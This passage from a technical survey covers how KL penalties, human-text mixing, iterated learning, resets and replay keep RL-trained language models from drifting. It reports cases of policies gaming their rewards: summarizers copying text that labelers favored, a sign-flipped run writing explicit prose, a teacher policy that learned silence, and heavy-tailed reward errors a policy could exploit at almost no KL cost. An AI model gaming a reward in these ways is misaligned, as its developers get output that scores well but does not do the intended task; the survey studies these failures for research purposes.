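where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The right-hand side equals β log Z − β · D(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero. Maximizing reward minus penalty is therefore the same as bringing the policy as close as possible to π*, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out.

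With the KL penalty, the exponent stays at r/β however long training runs, whereas the reward's influence grew with every update when there was no anchor. The favored token's log-odds therefore rise by only 1/β from their starting value of −6.9.

| β | Probability of the favored token | Favored tokens per text of 24 | KL divergence per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.07 | 0.02 nats |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 3 | 12 nats |
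| 0.1 | 0.96 | 23 | 154 nats |
| No penalty, in the limit | 1 | 24 | 166 nats |

The penalty limits drift in every case, but at β = 0.1 the limit is too loose to help. Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 turns a text with three odd words into one with hardly any normal ones. Doubling the reward would have the same effect, so a value of β that works for one reward may be too low for another. This is one reason to standardize reward scores. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that its scores for the starting model's texts had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

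A real policy may fall short of the target. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward at each KL distance. Their policies were still clearly below that estimate after two million continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the target as the posterior. In the token example, the prior odds are 1 to 999. At β = 0.2, one point of reward multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148, so the posterior odds are 148 to 999, which gives the 13% in the table. At β = 0.1, the same point multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which is enough to outweigh the prior.

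As β approaches zero, the evidence outweighs any prior, and the target collapses onto the highest-scoring text, as it does under plain reward maximization. Korbak and colleagues note that this would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. They also argue that the method works because of the penalty rather than reward maximization. RL without a penalty degenerates, while some methods that fit a model to a target distribution without RL get comparable results. Their account does not explain some regularities, such as another team's finding that reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence.

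### Fluent and bad

The KL penalty can keep text natural even when the policy is optimizing for the wrong goal, as an accident at OpenAI showed. While reorganizing their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The resulting policy optimized for low ratings while still producing natural language.

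The labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out when it had finished. They describe the output as "not gibberish but maximally bad", and suggest giving labelers a way to stop a run, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to halt a production line.

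The formula for the target explains why the penalty did not prevent this. It compares each text with what the starting model might write, and a model trained on web pages and novels gives explicit prose a modest probability. If one continuation in 1,000 were explicit, a policy that wrote only those, in their original proportions, would be 6.9 nats from the starting model, well within a target of 10 nats. The policy that filled its texts with a favored token was more than 150 nats away.

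Fluent text can exploit a reward even when the code has no bug. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarizers with the correct sign, and the models learned to copy. Sentences copied whole from the source made up 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% in their news summaries. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, and the researchers suspect that some labelers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The failure was mild because copied summaries were mostly accurate (29 out of 30 for news), but the researchers had wanted summaries in the model's own words. The KL penalty had little effect on copying because the starting model already did some of it.

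*Sequence Tutor* reports a similar case outside language, in which Jaques and colleagues trained a network to write the chemical formulas of drug-like molecules. The network favored simple molecules with many carbon atoms. These scored well on several parts of the reward, and the starting model already gave carbon a high probability. The molecules' average score for overall drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42.

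Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tested how little divergence such a strategy needs. Mixtral, an open language model, played a student, and a policy built on the same model played the teacher. Each student reply earned the teacher a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive it sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5.

A fixed β did not work in this setting. Either the policy found a strategy with such high reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the policy learned nothing. The researchers instead built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over the whole 256-token conversation.

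When allowed a KL divergence of 20 nats from the starting model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then did the same, and they exchanged empty turns, each worth half a point. The first few silences accounted for most of the divergence. After that, the starting model also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost none. With 10 nats, the policy did this less reliably. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the starting model's teaching better than the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat policy's in 89%.

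Fluent exploitation can incur only a small KL penalty for the same reason. Suppose the starting model would choose some dishonest approach to a task once in 1,000 attempts, then carry it out in normal prose. If the trained policy always chooses that approach, the choice adds 6.9 nats of divergence and the paragraphs that follow add almost none. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the whole plan is 0.69 points of reward. The divergence per token would look tiny over a long answer, which is why Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total.

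They also question whether the starting model is a good anchor. It only imitates people, and in an unfamiliar situation it has to assign some probability to things people would never do, especially simple ones. They estimate that fewer than one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence, yet the policy came close to doing so with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the starting model. They prove that, for an idealized imitator, the KL divergence needed to switch to a near-optimal strategy has an upper limit that does not depend on the amount of training data. They propose a cautious imitator that assigns low probability to anything a person might never do and asks for help when unsure, but nobody yet knows how to build one at scale. The experiment is stronger evidence about current models than the theorem, which concerns an algorithm no computer can run, but the experiment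 involved only one simple reward.

### When rare errors are enormous

In all these cases, the policy changes most of what it writes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this much change may not be necessary. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Their result depends on how quickly the reward's errors become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives a score above t to one in every t² texts from the starting model. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million texts. A policy that raises this to once in 1,000, and otherwise writes exactly as before, gains at least 10 points on average, yet its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.01 nats.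 A policy that instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 texts makes the same gain with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats.

No positive β prevents this, because the gain in average score stays the same while the KL penalty shrinks toward zero. The resulting policy would also be hard to spot, since 999 of its 1,000 texts would be ordinary. The texts' real quality would be no better than before, despite the higher average score.

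This cannot happen when errors are light-tailed. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.01 nats can raise the average by at most 0.14 points. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens.

The researchers then measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. The researchers also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's text, but its log-probability under that model was about −1,340. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13 nats to gain about 0.02 points of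 average reward. Here the penalty works as intended, and it would be similarly severe on other gibberish that reward models overrate. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible strings, so it cannot rule out worse errors.

The light tails are hard to reconcile with Stiennon and colleagues' finding that summaries got worse as the policy moved away from the supervised model. Kwa and colleagues argue that this happened because real errors are not independent of quality. The features that lead a reward model to overrate a text, such as a string of pleas for help, may also make the text worse. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

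A bounded reward, such as a check that returns 0 or 1, has no heavy tail. But capping a reward can introduce new errors. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Variety and the preference for normal wording

The formula for π* also predicts a loss of variety. For any two texts,

log [π*(y) / π*(y′)] = log [ρ(y) / ρ(y′)] + [r(y) − r(y′)] / β.

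*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) draws two consequences from this ratio. When rewards differ, even a small gap can change the odds enormously. At β = 0.001, a lead of 0.01 points multiplies them by 22,000, so the target distribution contains little besides the top-scoring text. When rewards are equal, the second term vanishes and the ratio stays the same as in the starting model, whatever β is. If the starting model wrote one correct solution 99 times as often as another, the perfectly trained policy does too. *SAGE* (2026) raises the same problem for rare but correct solutions.

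*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves a result that seems to contradict this one, but both are correct. It shows that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives every option that the starting model allows a probability above zero. That probability can be as low as one in a billion, in which case users would almost never see the text.

GX-Chen and colleagues address this by changing the reward. Among texts that already score well, their method raises the reward of the rarer ones by β times the log of how many times rarer they are. In the 99-to-1 example with β = 0.1, the rarer solution gets 0.46 extra points, which makes the two equally likely in the target distribution. In their experiments on language models and on models that design molecules, this increased variety without lowering quality.

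The KL penalty helps prevent language drift by preserving the relative probabilities of answers that earn the same reward. If a fluent answer and a garbled one both pass a check, the optimal policy under any positive penalty coefficient β favors the fluent one by the same ratio as at the start of training. An entropy bonus would eventually make the two equally likely. A reward that equalizes the probabilities of all correct answers could do the same if the policy ever sampled the garbled one, unless the check also covered wording.

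Other proposals change the objective itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that common outcomes stop crowding out rare ones and the penalty only has to keep the policy near the starting model. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) recommends replacing the usual KL divergence with other measures of distance, but a different measure may not preserve variety. Many researchers expected the KL divergence with its two distributions swapped to do so, but GX-Chen and colleagues found that its target also tends to concentrate on one kind of answer.

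### The few tokens that have to change

A KL penalty strong enough to preserve language can also stop a policy from learning. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied this with a small GPT-2 that added numbers by writing out each step. They trained it from scratch to add numbers of up to, say, seven digits, then used RL to teach it to add eight-digit numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

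Most of the written steps needed no change. The mistakes occurred at a few tokens where the model had to handle the extra digit and tended to treat the number as if it were shorter. The researchers call these critical tokens because one wrong choice there always led to a wrong answer. The starting model was noticeably less certain at these tokens than elsewhere. Under the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice often rose during training and then fell back to its initial level.

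One fix multiplies each token's penalty by a measure of the starting model's certainty. This measure is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one token and 0 when it spreads probability evenly over all tokens. Raising the measure to a power sharpens the difference. With an exponent of 10, a certainty of 0.87 reduces the penalty to about a quarter. The policy trained this way did clearly better on eight-digit sums and kept assigning a high probability to the right choice at critical tokens.

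The evidence for weighting the penalty by the starting model's certainty comes from a network with 85 million parameters and a rigid answer format. The weighting also does nothing when the starting model is confidently wrong, because the full penalty then applies. In ordinary prose, it would weaken the penalty wherever many words could come next, leaving room for new ideas but also for swapped nouns like those in the translation game. The recent recipes that omit the penalty avoid this trade-off.

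## Re-teaching, resetting and mixing in human text

A policy trained with a KL penalty can still write strange text if the reward for it outweighs the penalty. Other anchors change the text the policy trains on, or change its weights directly, instead of penalizing divergence. Some of them need no human text once RL begins.

### Seeded iterated learning

Seeded iterated learning uses an idea from research on how languages evolve. Each generation learns a language from a limited sample of what the previous one said, a constraint known as the learning bottleneck. Learners can't memorize every irregular expression from a few examples, so regular patterns survive better.

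Lu and colleagues apply the idea to a speaker and a listener that have already learned a human language:

1. Copy both agents. The originals are the students and the copies are the teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task, with no anchor.
3. Let the teacher speaker write messages, always taking its most likely next word, and train the student speaker to imitate them.
4. Freeze the student speaker and train the student listener to do the task with it.
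5. Copy the students to make the next teachers, and repeat.

In the translation game, step 2 lasts 4,000 updates, step 3 lasts only 200, and step 4 lasts 300. The student speaker never trains on the reward. It begins each round with the weights it had before the teacher's latest task training. In 200 updates it can learn patterns found in all the teacher's messages, but has little time to learn one-off oddities. Taking the most likely word also removes strange words the teacher writes only occasionally. The student would still learn a swap the teacher makes every time, such as "punk" for "child", so the teacher's training has to stay short.

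Lu and colleagues first tested this in a Lewis signalling game. Each object has five properties with five possible values each, which gives 3,125 possible objects. The speaker describes an object in five words, one per property, and the listener reconstructs it. The correct word for each value is fixed in advance, so drift is easy to measure. The agents learned the correct words from only 10 objects, after which they got about 65% right on new ones. They then practiced on 30 other objects with no correct messages to copy.

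Every method reached a perfect task score on the 30 practice objects. On the held-out objects, after unanchored training, the listener reconstructed more values than the speaker named correctly, so the pair had partly moved to a private code. Mixing in the 10 original examples had the same result. Seeded iterated learning finished with the highest scores for both reconstruction and correct words.

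The game also gave some evidence for the bottleneck. Longer imitation did no harm when the student copied the teacher's chosen words, but it lowered the student's language score when the student matched the teacher's full probabilities for every word. Those probabilities contain oddities that don't show up in the single most likely word.

The translation game gave the main result. The table shows the scores at the point in each run where the German was best. The fluency column is the negative log-likelihood of the English under a separate language model, so lower is more fluent. The last column shows how well another model could use the English message to pick the right picture out of 20.

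| Training | German score | English score | Fluency (lower is better) | Right picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before task training | 15.7 | 29.4 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Frozen speaker | 22.0 | 29.4 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| No anchor | 27.1 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Human translations mixed in, weight 0.1 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Human translations mixed in, weight 1 | 27.4 | 29.7 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Human translations mixed in, weight 5 | 24.6 | 30.8 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
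| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

Without an anchor, the English score falls by 14.9 points here, although the paper's text gives the 10.2 quoted earlier. Seeded iterated learning had the best German and the most fluent English, but its messages identified pictures no better than before, so imitation seems to have improved the wording more than the meaning. Mixing in human translations with a weight of 1 came within a point of seeded iterated learning's German score, so the advantage over that simpler method is small.

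After most imitation phases, the student's English was more fluent than its teacher's. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 updates and continued with ordinary task training, the English score immediately began to fall sharply while the German kept improving. The method therefore suppresses drift only while it runs. It also worked poorly on rare words. For a man climbing a rock wall in a harness, the student wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad".

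Each student continues from the previous one, so small changes can still accumulate over many rounds. Lu and colleagues tried restarting every student from the pretrained model, but the task score soon stopped improving.

A larger doubt is that the result may not hold in other setups. Noukhovitch and colleagues worked with the original researchers for many months but could not reproduce it in their own software. With small recurrent networks like the original ones, the method lost 4.9 points of English and gained 6.3 of German, while unanchored RL lost only 2.6 and gained 12.3. With Transformers, the method also did worse than unanchored RL in both languages. The students never outperformed the teachers they imitated. The team suspects the cause is a difference in the pretrained models.

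### Human text in every update, and a late collapse

Mixing supervised training into RL is the older remedy, and Lewis and colleagues used a version of it for their negotiating agents. In the translation game its loss is

L = L_task + α · L_human,

where L_human is the supervised loss on human translations. The weight α sets a trade-off, as the three settings in the table show.

This anchor can fail suddenly after seeming to work for a long time. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), the mixed method kept its English score for about 150,000 updates and then collapsed. The collapse was reproducible, and a larger α delayed it but lowered the German score.

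The researchers compared the directions in which the two losses pushed the speaker's weights. Early on, the two gradients were roughly perpendicular, so progress on one loss had little effect on the other. They began to point in opposite directions just as the English score collapsed. They may have conflicted because the human translations came from talks, while the task used picture captions. The timing is consistent with the conflict causing the collapse, but also with the reverse.

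Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse but had a different weakness. Its speaker gave human translations a much lower probability, so it had become worse at modeling how people write even though its own English was fluent. The supervised variant combines the methods by changing only the teacher's training:

- The teacher minimizes L_task + α · L_human.
- The student imitates the teacher's messages and sees neither the task loss nor the human text.

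Over five runs with different random seeds, this variant did about as well in German as either parent method, reached the highest English score and did not collapse. It predicted human translations better than plain seeded iterated learning, but not as well as mixing. Putting the human text into the student's training instead was unstable, and the results depended heavily on the proportions. Lu and colleagues tested the variant only in the translation game, so Noukhovitch and colleagues' failure to reproduce its parent method is relevant to the variant too.

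*Escaping Policy Contraction* (2026) proposes handling competing gradients more directly. Its method, CaPPO, calculates separate gradients for reward, entropy and KL divergence, then combines them into the shortest possible weighted average. A small enough step in that direction doesn't make any of the three objectives worse.

### Mixing pretraining text into RL on human feedback

The best-known use of mixing is InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the method PPO-ptx. Each update does three things:

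1. The policy answers customers' prompts, and a reward model scores the answers.
2. The program subtracts the usual KL penalty, with the supervised model as the reference.
3. The program samples ordinary pretraining text and adds a gradient that makes this text more likely.

The full objective, which training maximizes, is

average of R(x,y) over the policy's answers + γ · average of log π(x) over pretraining text,

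where R(x,y) is the reward minus the KL penalty and γ is the weight of the pretraining text.

The researchers added the last term because PPO with the KL penalty alone had lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks. They call this decline an alignment tax. It is milder than language drift, since the model still wrote good English. Mixing in pretraining text reduced the decline on every benchmark, and the model surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation. It still trailed GPT-3 in translation and on the reading tests DROP and SQuADv2.

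Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well than mixing in pretraining text. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient, β, the reward dropped considerably, yet scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered. Using GPT-3 instead of the supervised model as the reference gave similar results. Mixing with a suitable weight, γ, reversed the losses on both tests and reduced the reward only slightly. The penalty was probably less effective because it applies only to answers to customers' prompts, while changes to the shared weights can also affect the model's behavior on other kinds of text.

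Mixing has a blind spot of its own. Lu and colleagues show that training on human text amounts to minimizing the KL divergence with its two distributions swapped:

D(human ‖ π) = average of log [human(y) / π(y)], over texts y that people write.

Only π depends on training, so reducing this divergence means making human text more likely. Suppose a policy writes like a person half the time and only repeats the favored token from the earlier example the other half. Human text is then half as likely as before, and the swapped divergence is only 0.69 nats. The usual KL divergence from the starting model would be about 82 nats, because it averages over what the policy writes. PPO-ptx uses both terms, so the KL penalty applies to the policy's own answers and the pretraining text covers skills those answers don't use.

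Human raters noticed little difference between InstructGPT versions with and without pretraining text mixed into reinforcement learning, so the evidence for the extra pretraining term comes mainly from the benchmarks. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), an open study of PPO for chat models, tried the same objective to protect language skills and knowledge.

### Replaying the model's own text

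Many developers lack the original pretraining data, and recent work suggests they may not need it. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on one task after another and mixed in text the models had written earlier, which was enough to eliminate forgetting of the earlier tasks. Using a KL term to keep the models' word probabilities on that text unchanged worked slightly better than ordinary next-token training.

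Mixing and a KL penalty can also complement each other. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), replay alone cut forgetting about threefold in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Adding a very light KL term (β = 0.001) cut it more than sevenfold, and the models learned the new task as well as with standard fine-tuning. At β = 0.01, forgetting nearly vanished, but the models learned the new task slightly less well. Both papers concern supervised training on fixed data. In RL, the reward can keep pushing the model in one direction, so the same amounts of replay might not be enough.

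Developers already combine the two kinds of replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on the open Nemotron 3 Super, with a training mixture that included some of Nemotron's original post-training data and new text generated by the unmodified Nemotron. According to *Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization* (2026), replay is now ubiquitous, but developers usually fix the proportions in advance and can't adjust them as drift appears.

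*The Choice of Divergence* turns replay into a penalty for RL on verifiable rewards. Its method, DPH-RL, measures divergence on texts drawn from the starting model, so that model doesn't have to run alongside the policy during training, according to a summary on Hugging Face.

A policy can also replay its own earlier successes from the same RL run. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, first showed that the order in which a policy trains on its own texts can cause forgetting. They saved the successful answers from RL runs on logic puzzles, math and coding, then trained fresh copies of the starting model to imitate them. One copy trained on the answers in their original order and the other trained on them shuffled.

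The researchers measured how far each model had fallen from its best success rate on each problem. In all six combinations of model and subject, the copy trained in the original order had lost more than the shuffled copy. For Llama 3.2 3B on coding, the average loss was 12.4 percentage points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled. The original-order copy could solve 71.2% of problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 77.6% for the shuffled copy. The data were identical, so the difference came from order alone. This supports the idea that training a model on its own latest output is itself a cause of drift, even with a sound reward.

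Shuffling is impossible during RL because the later answers don't exist yet. Shen and colleagues therefore store correct answers as the policy produces them, and each update also raises the probability of a sample from this store. Compared with standard RL without a KL penalty, replay reduced forgetting, matched or improved first-attempt accuracy, and increased the range of problems the policy could solve given many attempts. These tests measured correctness rather than language. Replaying old answers should partly preserve earlier wording, but a correct answer in garbled English would also enter the store.

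### Elastic Reset

Elastic Reset works on the weights themselves. Noukhovitch and colleagues keep three sets: the policy θ in training, the starting model θ₀, and a moving average θ̄ of the policy. The procedure is:

1. Set the average equal to the starting model.
2. After every update of the policy, move the average slightly toward it: θ̄ ← ηθ̄ + (1 − η)θ, with η between 0.99 and 0.995.
3. At fixed intervals, replace the policy with the average.
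4. Replace the average with the starting model, and continue training.

Each run had two resets. In the translation game, the German score dropped slightly at the first reset and recovered within 5,000 updates. English improved sharply at the reset and did not fall back as far as before.

For tasks that use PPO, the method also keeps the value network, which predicts how much reward an unfinished text will earn. Its predictions are poor early in training. After a reset, the policy learns again with better predictions and can reach a high reward more directly. In a separate test, PPO with a value network that never improved reached the same reward but drifted further.

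With η = 0.99, the last 460 updates supply about 99% of the average. If the program updates the average at every step, as described, it contains almost nothing of the starting model by the first reset, which came after 23,000 updates in the translation game. The reset would mainly cancel random movements in the weights. It should do less against a change that the reward consistently favors, because every recent version of the policy would share that change.

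The translation results fit this reading. A version that skipped step 4 did just as well, while resetting straight to the starting model left the English score three points lower. Step 4 did help on a second task, in which GPT-2 completed film reviews and a classifier rewarded positive sentiment. Elastic Reset ended with a reward of 0.611 and a perplexity of 33.3 on human reviews, compared with 0.596 and 33.5 for PPO with a KL penalty. These gaps are within the margin of error. A clearer benefit was that Elastic Reset with no KL penalty did about as well as PPO with its best penalty.

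The largest test used LLaMA-7B, an open language model, to answer technical questions from the site StackExchange. Both methods used the same KL penalty. The reward figures are averages over three reward models, and the last column gives results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

| Model | Gain in reward | Perplexity on human answers | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
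| Before RL | 0 | 4.43 | 11.0% |
| PPO | 0.81 | 4.62 | 7.8% |
| Elastic Reset | 0.96 | 4.57 | 11.0% |

The model lost almost a third of its programming success with PPO and none with Elastic Reset. The researchers timed the resets by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting, so another developer would have to make that judgment again. ProRL, a recipe for long RL runs on reasoning problems, does roughly the opposite by resetting the reference model to a recent policy, which loosens the anchor.

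### Why one score is not a fair comparison

Noukhovitch and colleagues compare methods by a curve instead of a final score. They test each policy at regular intervals, plot its reward against its drift, and keep the point with the least drift at each level of reward. One method is better than another if it drifts less at every reward both can reach.

Comparing policies after the same number of updates can mislead, because researchers usually stop RL before it converges. A method that learns slowly will have drifted less at that point, even if it would drift just as much by the time it reached the same reward. In the film-review task, stronger KL penalties gave PPO better curves but slower learning, so comparing policies after a fixed number of updates could hide the advantage of those penalties.

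Comparing methods at a single reward doesn't settle which is better, since the ranking can change at another reward. For the StackExchange model, Elastic Reset was no better than PPO at low rewards, and perhaps slightly worse, but it drifted much less at high ones. In the translation game, mixing in human translations gave a final score 1 point lower in German but 4.4 points higher in English than using a KL penalty. Which method is better depends on how much drift a developer can accept.

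The curve is reliable only if its two measures are. Except in the final StackExchange results, the reward comes from the same scorer used to train the policy, so a policy further along the curve may be worse, as happened in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization runs.

### Blocking updates that widen the gap

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Degeneration-free Policy Optimization*, report that PPO can stop producing natural text even with a KL penalty. Their alternative, DfPO, filters the updates:

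1. Sample texts and estimate whether each token did better or worse than expected.
2. Mask out tokens for which a change in probability could move the policy away from the reference model.
3. Handle the remaining increases and decreases in probability separately, to improve the task score.

For example, if the policy already gives a token a higher probability than the reference model does, the mask drops that token from any update that would raise its probability further. It does this however high the reward is, whereas a high enough reward can outweigh a KL penalty. PPO's clipping is also a filter, but it doesn't use a fixed reference model.

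Jang and colleagues tested DfPO on continuing texts, making text less toxic, and writing sentences that require common sense. The method improved task scores while keeping the text natural, without an extra search for settings such as β. Like clipping, the mask may not fully prevent drift, because all tokens share the same weights and an update for one token can change the probabilities of others.

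The anchors discussed so far differ in what they hold in place, so a failure of one does not always carry over to another.

| Anchor | What it constrains | What it needs | Known failure or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen partner | Meaning | A partner trained on human language | The agent repeats whatever works on that partner |
| Human text mixed into RL | Wording and general skills | Human text and a suitable weight | Late collapse; private uses of normal sentences |
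| Reranking | Choice of utterance | A starting model that already writes useful candidates | Cannot learn a new utterance |
| RL on a code, with a frozen decoder | Wording | A decoder trained on human dialogues | Some loss of fluency remains |
| Fluency reward | Wording | A language model trained on similar text | Swapped meanings; overuse of common words |
| Picture reward | Meaning | Captioned pictures | Accepts bad grammar |
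| KL penalty | Probability of the policy's texts | The starting model running during RL | Fluent exploitation; gibberish if β is too low |
| Early stopping | Total movement | A measure of drift besides the reward | Text can deteriorate quickly while the reward rises |
| Seeded iterated learning | Wording | Repeated imitation phases | A failed reproduction; drift returns when it stops |
| Supervised seeded iterated learning | Wording | Imitation phases and human text | Tested in one game only |
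| Replay of earlier successes | Solutions already found | A store of correct answers | Can preserve odd wording too |
| Elastic Reset | Weights | A moving average and the starting weights | Timing of resets is a matter of judgment |
| DfPO | Updates to single tokens | A reference model | Shared weights can bypass the mask |

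## Reasoning traces trained on correct answers

Many recipes for training reasoning models leave out the KL penalty, the most common of these anchors. Their reward depends on the final answer, so the reasoning trace before it can drift without lowering the reward.

### Why the penalty disappeared

*CWM* (2025), Meta's report on an open model for writing code, describes a typical reward. On math problems, a response gets a reward of 1 if it contains exactly one marker that ends the reasoning and exactly one boxed answer, and that answer is correct. Otherwise, it gets −1.

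Although the check covers only the answer and its format, training changes the whole trace. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for large-scale RL, samples a group of responses to each question and computes an advantage for each one:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, including those in odd phrases.

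DAPO builds on GRPO but removes its KL term. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, does the same. Meta's engineers also found the penalty unnecessary for CWM once they loosened the upper clipping limit, which kept the policy from settling on a few choices too early. According to Lambert, developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to improve learning, and verifiable rewards are much harder to exploit than reward models. When Lambert and colleagues developed TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Their final recipe omits the penalty.

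The regularization that has returned limits the gap between the policy and its own recent rollouts, as already described for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, but does not anchor the policy's language. In TMax, training became less stable when tasks took more than 10 model turns, but not when they took fewer than five. DPPO, a recent method, estimates the divergence between the current policy and the one that generated the rollout at each token, and leaves out tokens where it is too large. CWM's training skips rollouts whose latest tokens came from a policy more than 100 training steps old.

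Meta's engineers saw gibberish in CWM's rollouts. It usually lowered the reward, so it became rarer early in training. Later it could become more common again, because some rollouts containing gibberish succeeded and training reinforced them. This happened especially in software engineering tasks, where an agent takes up to 128 turns and receives only one reward, at the end.

The engineers then rejected every rollout that contained a rare token to which the policy had assigned a probability below 1/128,256, the chance of picking it uniformly at random from the vocabulary. This filter stopped the increase. It catches strings of random tokens but would not catch a common word used with a new meaning. CWM's training also mixed in batches of supervised data, so the policy had some anchor even without a KL penalty.

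### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case of drifting traces is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained with RL directly from a pretrained model, without supervised examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages, and attributes the mixing to the pretrained model's training on several languages, especially English and Chinese. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, normally includes a KL penalty, so the lack of one may not have caused the mixing. Sullivan and Koller question whether the mixing counts as language drift, because bilingual people switch languages too.

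Before applying RL to the successor model, R1, DeepSeek trained it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The RL included a language-consistency reward for traces that stayed in one language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying that this reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance" but made the traces more readable.

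This drop in performance does not prove that the mixing had been useful, since any second reward can compete with the first. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, ran a more direct test on R1 and similar models. While a model wrote its trace, they blocked every token outside a chosen script, such as the Latin alphabet or Chinese characters. Restricting traces to Latin or Chinese script raised accuracy by up to 110%, which suggests that without this restriction the models did not always reason in the script that worked best for them.

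Wang and colleagues found the most language mixing when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. The mixing occurred mainly in the traces, while the answers usually stayed in the language of the question. They measured it by the entropy of the languages in a trace, which is zero when the whole trace is in one language. Mixing also increased with difficulty. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate R1, the entropy rose from 0.11 on elementary mathematics to 0.39 on college mathematics.

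That Llama model also mixed languages more than the version it started from (0.23 compared with 0.07 on logic puzzles). It had learned by imitating R1's outputs, so behaviors that arise in one model's RL may spread to others through ordinary supervised training.

### Cross-lingual collapse

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) studies a more complete change of language, which it calls cross-lingual collapse. The researchers translated GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, into five languages and trained small models on the translations with GRPO. The table shows results on translated test problems for Llama-3.2-3B in Ukrainian and Qwen-2.5-1.5B in Korean.

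| Model and training | Accuracy | Words in the question's language | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Ukrainian, before RL | 53.8% | 82.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama, Ukrainian, after RL | 70.9% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| The same, with less random sampling | 65.6% | 81.2% | 16.0% |
| The same, with Korean, Chinese and English problems added | 63.5% | 79.6% | 19.0% |
| Qwen, Korean, after RL | 43.1% | 94.0% | 3.6% |
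| The same, with harder problems added | 47.5% | 14.5% | 80.1% |

In the Ukrainian run, the model switched to English between about 100 and 250 training steps, just as accuracy rose sharply. On one sample problem, it reasoned in Ukrainian and got the wrong answer at step 100, then reasoned in English and got the right answer at step 200. The reward did not measure language, but it favored English because English traces succeeded more often, so each round of training made English more likely in the next.

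Sampling less randomly preserved most of the Ukrainian in the traces, probably because the policy then produced English less often and training had less English to reinforce. A language-consistency reward also kept the traces in Ukrainian. Both remedies reduced the gain in accuracy. Adding Korean problems alone did not stop the model from reasoning almost entirely in English.

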